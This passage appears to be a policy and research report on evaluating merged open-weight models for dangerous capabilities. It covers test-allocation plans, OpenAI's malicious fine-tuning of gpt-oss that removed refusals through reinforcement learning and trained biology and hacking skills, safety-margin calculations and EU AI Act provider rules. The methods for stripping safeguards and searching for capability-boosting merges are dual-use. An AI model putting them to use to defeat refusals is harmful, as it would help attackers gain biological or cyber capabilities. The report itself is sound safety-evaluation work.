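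Large merges can keep some of their parents' abilities. On one coding test, the five-way Llama merge scored 56.9%, slightly above its best parent's 55.8%, probably because several parents could already do the task. A dangerous capability found in a large merge is therefore worth investigating, but finding none clears only the merge that was tested.

Software testers use a more sophisticated method called a covering array, a short list of tests in which every combination of any two settings, or any three, appears at least once. *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019) cites studies in which testing combinations of two to four inputs was enough to find more than 90% of software failures. Researchers have also applied covering arrays to machine learning, but to a model's inputs and data rather than to sets of models. *TestifAI* (2026),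 for example, describes using them to test combinations of distortions in a model's inputs.

If pairwise software testing were applied to merging, each parent would be a setting with two values, in or out. Ten tests would cover every in-or-out combination of every pair among a hundred parents, but the average test would merge about fifty parents, each with a fiftieth of the weight. A bug caused by two software settings usually appears whatever the other settings are, but a skill that comes from two parents can disappear when 48 others are merged with them.

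Limiting the size of the merges makes the method much less efficient. A merge of three parents covers three pairs, so covering all 4,950 pairs would take at least 1,650 tests. Covering them in 200 tests would require merges of at least eight parents. Covering arrays are more useful for recipes, where they can ensure that every method appears with every coefficient. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) notes that testers must first reduce continuous settings to a few values, so coefficients between those values would be untested.

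### Ways to spend a fixed budget

Random sampling is the only one of the usual strategies that lets testers estimate what percentage of the whole list is dangerous, but it is a poor way to find rare dangers. Suppose 10 of the 4,950 pairs are dangerous. Testing 200 pairs at random would find at least one of them 34% of the time. Even a fairly crude ranking is worth having. If it placed half of the dangerous pairs in its top tenth, testing 200 pairs chosen at random from that tenth would find at least one about 92% of the time.

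The check for complementary parents is one such ranking. *Exploring Model Kinship for Merging Large Language Models* (2024) offers some support for it, finding that merges of dissimilar models are riskier but can produce larger gains, while merges of very similar ones tend to stop improving. On a single subject, however, merging related parents can produce larger gains. When Wang, Gu and colleagues added specialists to 32-billion-parameter merges one at a time, the largest improvement outside a specialist's own subject came from a biology model, which improved the loss on chemistry text. Mathematics models made the science results slightly worse. Evaluators should therefore also test pairs in which both parents are strong on the same dangerous subject.

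Mergeability scores can help rank the pairs, but they measure how well a merge keeps existing skills. *Predicting Mergeability of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning Updates* (2026) recommends reporting the worst retention as well as the average, and warns against using a low score to drop safety adapters without telling anyone.

Testing the most downloaded parents covers the merges that people are most likely to make. In the November 2026 count of adapters, the top 1% received 30% of recent downloads and the top 10% received 51%. But popularity is a poor guide to capability. *Discovering Hidden Gems in Model Repositories* (Kahana, Horwitz and Hoshen, 2026) tested more than 2,000 models and found a rarely downloaded version of Llama-3.1-8B that scored 96.0% on school mathematics, compared with 83.2% for the best popular version. Over 90% of the strong but unpopular models it found had no documentation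 of the relevant skill. An evaluator who relies on downloads would overlook such a parent, which an attacker could find by testing models.

A search for the most dangerous merge comes closest to what an attacker would do. *AutoMerge* (2026) describes a search method that an evaluator can use with a danger score as the target. After each test, a statistical model predicts the scores of other recipes and the uncertainty of each prediction, and the evaluator then tests the most promising recipe. If the search succeeds, the evaluator has made a dangerous model and must keep it secure or delete it.

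Searching for good merge coefficients can raise scores a lot, but in Liu and colleagues' tests it did no better than ordinary training. Plain averages of 30 random public adapters scored 49.6% on the 62 tasks, while merges with coefficients tuned on 100 examples of each task scored 65.2%. An adapter trained from scratch on the same examples scored 65.7%. Adding the trained adapter to the pool and tuning the coefficients again raised the score to 67.5%, but replacing all the public adapters in that pool with random numbers gave almost the same result, 67.2%.

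Most public adapters therefore contributed no relevant skill. Liu and colleagues did get a clear benefit from adapters they had trained on related tasks, but this benefit disappeared as they removed the most closely related ones. This suggests that useful merge partners are rare, and that evaluators should begin their search with parents that score well on the dangerous task or one of its parts.

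### A plan for 200 tests

Published examples of developers testing merges before release are hard to find. Hu and colleagues measured hazardous knowledge in 18 merges, but each combined a model only with its own base. In their Llama experiment, Wang, Gu and colleagues measured refusals in all 26 merges of five parents, but not hazardous knowledge. Neither group was a developer checking a model it was about to release, so the plan below is not based on established practice.

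Suppose an evaluator has a hundred fine-tunes of one base model, has already tested each one's skills and refusals, and can run 200 full tests on merges of them. In each test, the evaluator asks the merge 1,000 questions about dangerous capabilities with its refusals removed, and separately measures how often the merge complies under attack.

| Tests | Merges | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 20 suspicious pairs, four recipes each | Find dangers that the parents' scores point to |
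| 40 | A search among recipes for the four pairs that score highest | Imitate an attacker |
| 60 | Random pairs, with each of 20 recipes used three times | Limit the dangerous share of the list |
| 20 | Pairs of the most downloaded parents, with default settings | Cover the merges that people are likely to make |

Of the suspicious pairs, fifteen have the highest combined limits, and five join parents that are both strong on the same dangerous subject. Each pair needs to be merged with several recipes because the score can depend heavily on the recipe. The Japanese mathematics merge, for example, ranged from 4.4% to 52.0%. Plain averaging, full-strength task arithmetic, TIES and DARE with TIES would be a reasonable set. The evaluator tests these pairs first because the results determine where to search.

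The search uses 10,000 questions for each of the four pairs, the equivalent of ten full tests. The evaluator puts 9,000 of them into 180 short tests of 50 questions each and uses the other 1,000 for a full test of the highest-scoring merge. The search can also add a third parent or give groups of layers their own coefficients. Random questions are good enough for the short tests, since Mencattini and colleagues found that they worked as well as questions chosen in more complicated ways. Kahana and colleagues reduced the effect of luck by giving the models they compared the same questions.

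The merge that scores highest on a short test needs a full test on new questions because the short test is imprecise. With 50 questions and a true score of 40%, the measured score has a standard error of about seven points. If all 180 merges had that true score and their errors were independent, the highest measured score would be about 19 points too high by chance.

**The random pairs** guard against the evaluator being wrong about what looks suspicious. Using every recipe equally often prevents an unlucky draw from leaving one out. The sample is limited to pairs because, under the scaling law, large merges bring little further average gain, and because the best mathematics scores in the Llama experiment fell as the number of parents grew. The third parents in the search partly check that choice.

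Twenty tests of popular pairs are enough for a basic check of the merges people are likely to upload. This group is small because popularity is a weak predictor of danger, but it is worth including because a dangerous merge that thousands of people might make by accident would be especially important to find.

The proportions are a judgement. Almost all the evidence for them comes from harmless skills, mostly in models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, and no study has compared these strategies on dangerous capabilities. An evaluator mainly worried about accidental merges should move tests from the search to the popular pairs. If any merge proves dangerous, the evaluator should use the remaining tests to find out whether one parent, a particular pair or the recipe is the cause.

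If all 200 tests are clean, the evaluator can conclude from the 60 random ones, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about 5% of the 99,000 listed merges are dangerous, to the extent that the tests can detect danger. Up to about 4,800 merges could still be dangerous. The evaluator can't include the other 140 tests in this calculation because those merges weren't chosen at random. Those tests show only that the 20 most suspicious pairs passed with four common recipes, and that a search of about 180 recipes found nothing dangerous in each of four pairs.

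A hub could reasonably use this result to stop prioritizing these merges and move on to another family of models, but it would not justify a developer's claim that no dangerous merge of the published weights exists. The result also goes out of date as new parents appear. For each new parent, the evaluator should test its skills and refusals, compare it with the existing hundred parents, and build merges with its most suspicious partners.

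## Estimating the worst case when most merges go untested

Even two hundred clean tests leave thousands of possible merges unchecked, along with every merge whose other parent doesn't exist yet. A developer about to publish a model's weights can instead train the model to be as dangerous as possible, test that version, and use its score to estimate how dangerous anyone could later make the model. If that version scores well below the level that would cause concern, the developer may not need to predict which merges people will make.

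OpenAI did this in 2025 before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss. It didn't merge gpt-oss with anything, so the result is useful here only if a developer's own training can stand in for what a merge partner would add.

### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) call the method malicious fine-tuning. They imitated an attacker who has technical expertise, can collect specialist data and can spend at least a million dollars on computing, but cannot train a comparable model from scratch. They started from a nearly finished version of gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two gpt-oss models.

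First, they removed the model's refusals using reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. They rewarded answers that complied with unsafe requests. The refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general abilities.

For biology, OpenAI trained gpt-oss to search the web while it reasoned. The training data included public biology questions (including WMDP), OpenAI's own data on practical laboratory knowledge, and the browsing tasks used for its Deep Research product. Early experiments showed that the model was furthest behind human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, so the team had another model, o3, insert errors into real protocols and trained gpt-oss to find them.

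They compared the result with o3, a closed model whose refusals they had also removed. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" capability level, and a model reaches that level in biology if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known threats. They also compared the result with the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking.

| Biology test | What it measures | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Against the open-weight models |
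|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge | Practical knowledge that is hard to find in print | One point higher | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | Finding errors in laboratory protocols | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
| Gryphon free response | Long answers about the stages of creating a threat | Lower | No clear difference |
| TroubleshootingBench | Explaining failures in 52 unpublished protocols | Lower | Clearly higher |

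On the Gryphon test, the released version of gpt-oss scored zero because it refused every question. The fine-tuned version scored above the human experts' 20%, but did worse than experts at debugging protocols. On four other tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, it did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1 with web access.

For cyber attacks, the team trained a separate model on 264 hacking challenges, giving it a command line and a browser. Its scores on professional-level challenges rose slightly, within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. In five simulated networks, where an attacker has to chain several steps, every model scored 0% unless it received hints. The original gpt-oss had never refused these tasks, so removing refusals didn't help, and browsing helped the model make progress only 4% of the time. Most failures came from weaknesses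 in general skills, such as managing time badly or giving up on a promising approach.

Wallace and colleagues also estimated what an attacker could gain by trying repeatedly. If $p$ is the success rate of a single attempt, they modelled the share of challenges solved within $k$ attempts as

$$1-(1-p)^{k^{\alpha}}$$

If attempts were independent, $\alpha$ would be 1. A value below 1 allows for a model's tendency to fail the same way each time. Solving 75% of the professional challenges would take an estimated 367 attempts at each, based on the fitted curve. An attacker could make that many attempts when searching public code for flaws, but would risk discovery when attacking a live system.

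A modest gain from merging could reduce this number considerably. For example, if $\alpha$ is 0.6 and $p$ is 5% (both invented values), reaching 75% takes about 240 attempts. If a merge doubled $p$ to 10%, it would take about 73.

### The decision to release

Wallace and colleagues concluded that publishing the weights might add a little to the biological capabilities already available but would not advance them much, and they report that this contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish them. They based the conclusion on the fine-tuned model being generally no better than o3, which was below the danger level, and on other open-weight models already coming close to gpt-oss on most of the biology tests.

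The second comparison probably makes gpt-oss look riskier than it was, because the team did not give the other open-weight models the same training. But this kind of comparison can understate risk over time because, as Wallace and colleagues point out, a series of releases could reach a dangerous level even if each one adds little to the last.

Other developers have disclosed less or taken a different approach. Meta published its most advanced open-weight models in 2025 without any public assessment against its own safety framework, according to *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025). The Chinese developer Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages in 2026. Vetted security partners first tested the model in controlled settings, then Z.AI widened access, and it published the weights last, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues,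 2026), which Z.AI co-wrote. The paper does not mention whether anyone trained the model to be as dangerous as possible or merged it with another.

Staged release gives outsiders time to find problems in the original model. It reveals much less about merges, because most people cannot start merging until the last stage, when the developer can no longer withdraw the weights.

### Can fine-tuning stand in for merging?

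There is a good argument that it can. A partner usually has to share the released model's base to merge well, so if the base is new, no partners exist on the day of release. Every later partner will come from someone fine-tuning the same weights, which the developer can do too. The developer can also train one model on all the data at once, which avoids interference between task vectors. In the activation-oracle experiments, the jointly trained model found the hidden word about twice as often as the best merged model did.

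The gpt-oss results offer some further support. If a well-funded team could barely improve the model's hacking, a specialist model trained by a hobbyist might not add much more. More biology text might not help much either. OpenAI cut several biology datasets roughly in half before the main training of gpt-oss, yet with refusals removed, gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini, which was trained without that cut.

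That last result may not apply to other models. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites other experiments in which filtering did greatly reduce biological knowledge. A merge partner trained on the missing material could restore that knowledge, although heavy further training tends to move a model's weights too far for a good merge.

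A partner may also have skills learned from data the developer couldn't get. Wallace and colleagues describe their training data as fairly small and incomplete. For example, they had plenty of code-breaking challenges but no examples of zero-days, which are software flaws the maker doesn't yet know about. A security company might have thousands, and could publish a specialist model trained on them for defensive work.

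The hacking model failed mostly because it lacked general skill at long tasks. Many people fine-tune models for that skill without any harmful purpose, and merging with one of those models might supply it, so relying on this test to cover merges is risky. OpenAI also trained separate models for biology and hacking, so neither result covers a task that needs both.

Even with the same data, fine-tuning doesn't always do better than merging. The tuned Japanese mathematics merge beat the best fine-tuned parent by about nine points. The Thai reasoning merge did best when its makers fine-tuned one parent before merging it. An attacker can do both, so a test limited to fine-tuning misses some of the most promising attacks.

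The developer trains its worst-case version once, before release, but other people can keep improving merge partners for years. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) proposes that developers describe the attacker they have in mind by six attributes, including money and time horizon. Merging makes the time horizon matter more, because better partners may appear after release. It makes money matter less, because an attacker can download the results of someone else's expensive training for free.

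A worst-case test gives only a lower bound on the worst case. If a developer modifies a model and it reaches 45%, the worst case is at least 45% and could be higher, because another attacker might find a better method. Tse and colleagues write that simulated tampering gives "tighter upper bounds" on what an attacker could extract from a model, but the result can serve as an upper limit only if the developer adds a margin for what it failed to find.

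### Calculating a safety margin

Write $C$ for the score of the most dangerous version the developer managed to produce, $e$ for the margin of error in that score, and $G$ for the largest plausible further gain from any later modification, including merging. If $T$ is the score at which the model would become dangerous, the developer should release the weights only if

$$C + e + G < T$$

The developer can measure $C$ and calculate $e$. Experts have to choose $T$, which is hard for any model, merged or not. The evidence on merging matters for $G$.

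Suppose a dangerous task requires both specialist knowledge and planning, and success at the two parts is independent. After worst-case training, a model succeeds at the knowledge part 90% of the time and at the planning part 50% of the time, so it completes 45% of tasks. The danger threshold is 60%. With 500 test tasks, the standard error is about 2.2 points, so a one-sided 95% margin adds 3.7 points. The developer can therefore release the weights only if $G$ is below 11.3 points.

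The table uses four possible values of $G$. The first three come from experiments described in earlier sections.

| Basis for the further gain | Gain | Total | Below 60%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A trained adapter merged with public ones, 62 harmless tasks | 2 points | 51% | Yes |
| Japanese mathematics merge, compared with the best fine-tuned parent | 9 points | 58% | Yes |
| Thai reasoning merge, compared with the fine-tuned Thai parent | 13 points | 62% | No |
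| Combined limit with a partner that plans correctly 80% of the time | 27 points | 76% | No |

The decision depends entirely on which row the developer believes. The first three gains are single results on harmless skills, not measured maximums. They come from models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, whose fine-tuning cost far less than OpenAI's. Merging might have added less after more thorough fine-tuning, or more with a longer search or a better partner model.

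A gain in percentage points on one test also can't be applied directly to another. On the logit scale from the item response model, going from 43.2% to 52% is a gain of 0.35 logits. A gain of 0.35 logits would take a model from 45% to about 54%, but from 10% to only about 14%.

The last row has a firmer basis because it is calculated from the parts of the task, knowledge and planning. The worst-case model has the knowledge to complete 90% of tasks, and a partner that plans correctly 80% of the time would raise the combined limit to 0.9 × 0.8 = 72%. Merges usually fall short of this limit, so using it will block some releases that would have been safe, but a merge can also exceed it.

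By the same calculation, a margin can shrink after release as partners improve. In this example, the total reaches 60% once a partner plans correctly about 62.6% of the time. If the best available partner plans correctly 50% of the time today and partners improve by five percentage points every three months, the margin will be gone in about eight months. A developer could test the partners again then, but could not take back the released weights.

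A developer can measure part of $G$ before release. After the worst-case training, it could train separate specialists from the same base, merge them with its most dangerous version using a tuned recipe, and record how much further the score rises. This would be especially useful if each specialist learned from data that the worst-case version hadn't seen, because fine-tuning covers that case worst. The largest gain found this way would still be only a lower bound on $G$, just as the tested score is only a lower bound on the worst case.

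The evidence doesn't yet support a specific value for $G$. If the danger threshold is 60% and a developer's worst-case version scores 10%, the developer can reasonably proceed without one. If it scores 45%, whether to proceed depends on $G$, and a small value would be hard to defend.

### What the 2026 framework requires

Tse and colleagues write that developers need to test a model's capabilities after adversarial fine-tuning before they release its weights. They also want developers to set lower danger thresholds for open-weight models than for closed ones, because nobody can monitor or withdraw released weights. The lower thresholds are in effect a safety margin, but they give no figure for it.

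The framework mentions merging once, in a list of attacks on safeguards that worst-case analysis has to cover, along with pruning, distillation and model editing. The list concerns whether safeguards survive, and the framework does not mention that a merged model might have a capability its parents lacked. It also doesn't specify a merging test, so a developer could comply by merging its model with one uncensored copy and measuring refusals.

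After the analysis, the developer places the model in one of three zones. A model enters the green zone, which allows full release, only if the remaining risk is broadly acceptable for both the original and modified versions, such as uncensored or maliciously fine-tuned ones. In the yellow zone, the developer restricts access or releases the model in stages, and in the red zone it suspends the release.

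Under the framework, developers should also test again after a material change, such as new training data or new tools, but the listed changes are all ones a developer makes to its own model. Another test would not be required if someone else published a powerful new model that could be merged with it, although developers are expected to review periodically whether capabilities in general have changed. The framework also covers only models near the frontier, which excludes most of the models in the merging experiments.

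The EU's Code of Practice covers later modifications less directly, by asking signatories to name foreseeable conditions that would undermine their safety case. Özcan and colleagues add that the Code recognises how hard it is to monitor open-weight models and encourages developers to focus on safeguards before release and on warning the people who build on the model.

### When merging makes someone a provider

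The EU's AI Act puts the main duties on a model's "provider", usually whoever develops it and places it on the market. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), someone who modifies another company's model becomes the provider of the new version only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computation used to train the original.

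That test suits further training, which usually has to be extensive to change a model much, but not merging, which can change a model's abilities with almost no computation. It is also unclear how much computation to count for a merge. For models with systemic risk (generally those trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations), the guidelines include the computation that trained the original weights in the total for a model made by combining them. They do not specify how this applies when an outsider merges two published models.

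Suppose the original model has 400 billion parameters and took $3 \times 10^{25}$ operations to train. The threshold for a modification is then $10^{25}$. The partner comes from the same base and had a further $3 \times 10^{23}$ operations of fine-tuning.

| What counts towards the modification | Operations | Share of the original's training | Does the merger become a provider? |
|---|---|---|---|
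| Only the arithmetic on the weights | About $10^{12}$ | Almost none | No |
| The partner's fine-tuning as well | $3 \times 10^{23}$ | 1% | No |
| All the training behind the partner's weights | About $3 \times 10^{25}$ | About 100% | Yes |

The last reading would make almost anyone who merged two large models a provider, which conflicts with the European Commission's *General FAQ*, where modifiers become providers only in "exceptional circumstances". This reading would also count the shared base twice. The first two readings therefore seem more likely, and under both, an ordinary merge falls far below the threshold. Because the test is only indicative, the Commission could still decide that a particular merge had changed a model enough for whoever merged it to count as a provider.

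The question hardly matters for smaller models, because only providers of models with systemic risk have to test for severe dangers. By the Commission's formula, training a 14-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens takes about $1.3 \times 10^{24}$ operations, roughly an eighth of the usual threshold for systemic risk. The law also counts a model as supplied only if that is part of a commercial activity, whether paid or free, so a hobbyist's merge might fall outside these rules altogether.

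In the European Commission's example, a developer who uploads a model to someone else's repository remains the provider, so the model hub isn't the provider either. For most merges, then, the original developers are the only providers, and it is uncertain how far their duties extend to models that other people make from theirs. The Commission reasons that an original provider cannot reasonably foresee the change in risk from modifications above the one-third threshold. This suggests that it may expect providers to foresee the change from smaller modifications, which would include most merges, but the guidelines do not state that.

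Under a separate rule for finished products, someone who modifies an AI system so that it becomes high-risk may become its provider, according to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026). This could apply to a company that builds a merged model into a medical product, for example, but not to someone who only uploads the weights.

The guidelines are not legally binding, and the EU has amended the AI Act since they appeared. The changes apply from 27 July 2026 (Mayer Brown, *EU AI Act News*, 2026), so anyone relying on the one-third test should check that it still holds. The Commission gained the power to fine providers on 2 August 2026, and three weeks later its AI Office sent its first formal requests for information (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The Commission can also order a provider to recall a model from the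 market, but a recall can't remove copies that people have already downloaded.

### Who should have to test a merge

Tse and colleagues treat responsibility for harmful modifications as an open question. Casper and colleagues add that open-weight models often pass through many hands in several countries, which makes it harder to tell who is accountable for harm. Responsibility could fall on the original developers, the person who makes the merge or the hub that hosts it.

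The argument for holding the original developer responsible is that only it can act before the weights are published, which nobody can reverse. It usually has more money, computing power and expertise than anyone later in the chain. It can also run the dangerous training in private and decide not to publish. But the developer doesn't choose the partner model or the merge recipe. If a merge becomes dangerous because of a partner that someone else trained two years later, holding the first developer fully responsible seems unfair. It might also discourage developers from publishing weights, which would hurt researchers and small companies a great deal.

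The person who makes a merge knows exactly which parents and recipe were used, decides whether to publish the result, and has only one model to test instead of thousands. But someone who can merge nine models in four minutes may have no budget for testing and no access to good tests of dangerous capabilities, some of which are too hazardous to publish. An attacker would ignore a duty to test and keep the merge private, so imposing that duty on people who merge models would mainly catch those who create a dangerous model by accident.

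Hubs see far more merges than any developer. They can trace a model's parents, compare the model with known uncensored models and stop distributing it. Tse and colleagues consider such platforms a natural place for access controls once the developer has lost control of the weights. However, they note that restrictions on an original model often disappear when someone uploads a modified version. A hub also can't see merges on private computers, and a user can upload a removed model elsewhere. Requiring full tests for dangerous capabilities on every upload would probably make hosting too expensive for all but the largest companies.

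Given these limits, it seems sensible to divide the work according to what each party can do. Developers should carry out the worst-case training, merge the result with their own specialist models, and publish the margin they assumed, along with each model's scores on the separate skills where that is safe. People who publish merges should have to name the parents and the recipe, which takes almost no effort, and should test the merge themselves if the parents' scores make it suspicious. Hubs could then check the stated parents against the weights and pass the most suspicious merges to a testing body with access to restricted tests. The obvious candidates to pay for that body are the developers whose models people merge most often.
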